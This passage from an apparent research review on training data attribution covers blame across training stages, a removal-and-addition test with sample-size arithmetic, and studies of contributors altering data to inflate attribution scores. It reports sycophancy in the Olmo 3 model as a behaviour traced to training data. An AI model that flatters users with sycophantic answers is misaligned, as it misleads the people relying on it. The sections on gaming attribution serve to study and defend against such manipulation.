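Confirming that a warning method works requires recording its predictions before training, on datasets and models that were not used to build it. Chen and colleagues' design meets this standard. But when they removed the flagged examples from a real dataset, the benefit was clear only on multiple-choice questions, with little sign of it in open-ended conversations. Filtering based on a warning therefore needs its own removal test.

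### Assigning blame

Annotators, data curators and developers usually control different stages of training, so settling a dispute about blame requires knowing the effect of each stage. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect as the final model's behavior minus the behavior of a model that skipped that stage but went through the others. It estimates this difference by following each of the stage's updates through the rest of training, accounting for momentum and weight decay.

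Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of skipping each of three training stages. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98 for a classifier of toxic comments and between 0.55 and 0.84 for a classifier of faces. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage, so the estimates are least reliable for early stages. It is not yet known whether the method works for large models.

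An accurate estimate of a training stage's effect still wouldn't settle who is to blame. Skipping pretraining would remove almost every behavior a language model has, yet nobody would blame the pretraining team for everything the model does. It is more useful to compare the stage as it was carried out with how the people in charge should have carried it out. This requires a norm, such as a duty to check preference labels or to test for sycophancy before release. One can then repeat the stage following that norm and see whether the behavior disappears.

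Blame also depends on what people could have foreseen. Researchers who read the data in Ye and colleagues' study did only a little better than guessing, so it would be harsh to blame a curator just for failing to spot a side effect by reading. It would be more reasonable to blame a developer who had better forecasting tools and didn't use them. Neither human annotators nor a reading of the pairs could have revealed Olmo 3's sycophancy, so the people best placed to notice it were those who could test the model before and after DPO.

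### A minimum test

A claim that certain examples are responsible for a behavior should pass at least four checks before anyone relies on it:

1. Removing the examples changes the behavior more than removing an equal number of random ones.
2. The difference holds up over several seeds, with a new random set for each run.
3. The model keeps its general abilities.
4. Adding the examples to data that doesn't produce the behavior makes the behavior appear.

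The comparison with random examples matters because deleting random examples can also weaken a behavior, as it did in Rosser and Lee's test with bad financial advice.

How many replies and runs the test needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose removal lowers the rate of sycophantic replies from 20% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, one needs

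(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

scored replies per condition. This assumes that the replies are independent. Replies to the same question tend to be alike, so 900 replies to 44 questions are worth fewer than 900 replies to different questions.

This calculation also ignores the differences between training runs. If the rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points from run to run, the number of runs per condition is

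2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 5² ≈ 10,

even if each run's rate is known exactly. With 900 replies from each run the number rises to about 11, and with 100 replies from each it rises to about 19. Comparing the full data, the suspect removal and the random removal would then take at least 30 runs, which is practical for fine-tuning a small model but not for pretraining a large one.

More replies can't make up for too few runs. Suppose someone trains one model per condition and scores 900 replies from each. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, a standard test would show a significant difference more than half the time even if the removal had no effect. Matlin and colleagues suggest at least three seeds in an example protocol for pretraining. With three runs per condition and the same variation between runs, the test would reliably detect only falls of about 12 points or more. Using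 the same seeds in every condition can reduce the number of runs needed.

For general abilities, the same protocol sets limits in advance, such as a drop of at most half a percentage point in accuracy on unrelated tests. A small test would rarely detect a drop that size, so finding no significant drop isn't enough. At around 60% accuracy, ruling out a half-point drop takes about 120,000 answers per condition, or fewer if one compares the models question by question.

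The last check is more informative when the examples are added to different data, since putting them back where they came from only recreates the original dataset. Rosser and Lee, for example, added documents about refusal to a set of programming problems. The comparison should again be an equal number of random examples. If adding the examples changes the behavior but removing them doesn't, other examples in the original data probably have the same effect. In the reverse case, the examples may depend on something else in that data.

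### When a cheap proxy is enough

Many developers will object that this is unnecessary. If a few hundred bad examples cause a behavior, developers may be able to find them for a few dollars with a text search, a probe or a language-model judge, and deleting them will solve the problem. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* cites several studies in which simple similarity methods did about as well as gradient methods at tasks such as tracing facts. Developers also don't need to prove that plainly harmful data caused a fault before deleting it.

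This objection is right when the cause is concentrated, but when the cause is diffuse, the same method can fail completely, as the probe method did when Blank and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3's sycophancy. So it makes sense to start with the method that needs less compute and check whether it worked. One can delete the top 1%, 5% and 25% of its ranking, retrain each time, and compare the results with random deletions of the same size. If the behavior disappears after a small targeted deletion but survives the random ones, the cause is concentrated and a method that needs more compute is unnecessary.

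If the behavior persists, either the cause is diffuse or the ranking is bad. Planting a small batch of examples with a known effect shows whether the method can find a concentrated cause. Training on ever smaller random samples gives a rough estimate of how many examples contribute. If it takes about m contributing examples to produce the behavior, and the behavior starts to fail when the sample is a fraction f of the data, then roughly m/f examples in the full dataset contribute. Suppose 50 examples are enough and the behavior fails once the sample falls below 1% of a million examples. About 5,000 examples then contribute, which is few enough to delete if one can find them. If the behavior fails only below 0.01%, the estimate is 500,000, or half the data, and it would be better to add or rewrite examples.

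### Choosing a method to suit the answer

Different methods can support different conclusions about the same model, so anyone with a stake in the result has a reason to choose the method that favors them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) shows how much a stake in the result can matter when a developer pays contributors according to attribution scores. In one setting, a contributor supplied about 3.5% of the data. The table gives that contributor's share of the payment before and after they altered their data to raise their score.

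| Method | Original data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Influence function | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| TRAK | 3.9% | 9.4% |

The contributor would have raised their share more by persuading the developer to use influence functions instead of Data Shapley than they did by altering the data under Data Shapley. The alterations worked under all three methods, although the contributor didn't know which one the developer would use. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, likewise found that people can systematically tamper with influence scores, at least for simple classifiers. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution has rarely considered participants who try to cheat.

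Parties to a dispute about a language model have just as much room to choose figures that support their case, even if every figure is accurate. A company accused of copying a text could report the text's self-influence, which may be low because the training data contains near-copies. The text's owner could instead report how easily the model reproduces it, which the near-copies make easier. A developer could blame Olmo 3's sycophancy on the SFT data by citing tests in which the user names a wrong answer, or on the preference data by citing tests in which the user doesn't.

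Before anyone computes a score, the best protection is for the parties to agree on the behavior measure, the change to the data, the training process and what result would count against the claim. If outsiders can get the data and a checkpoint from before the disputed stage, they can retrain the model and check the answer.
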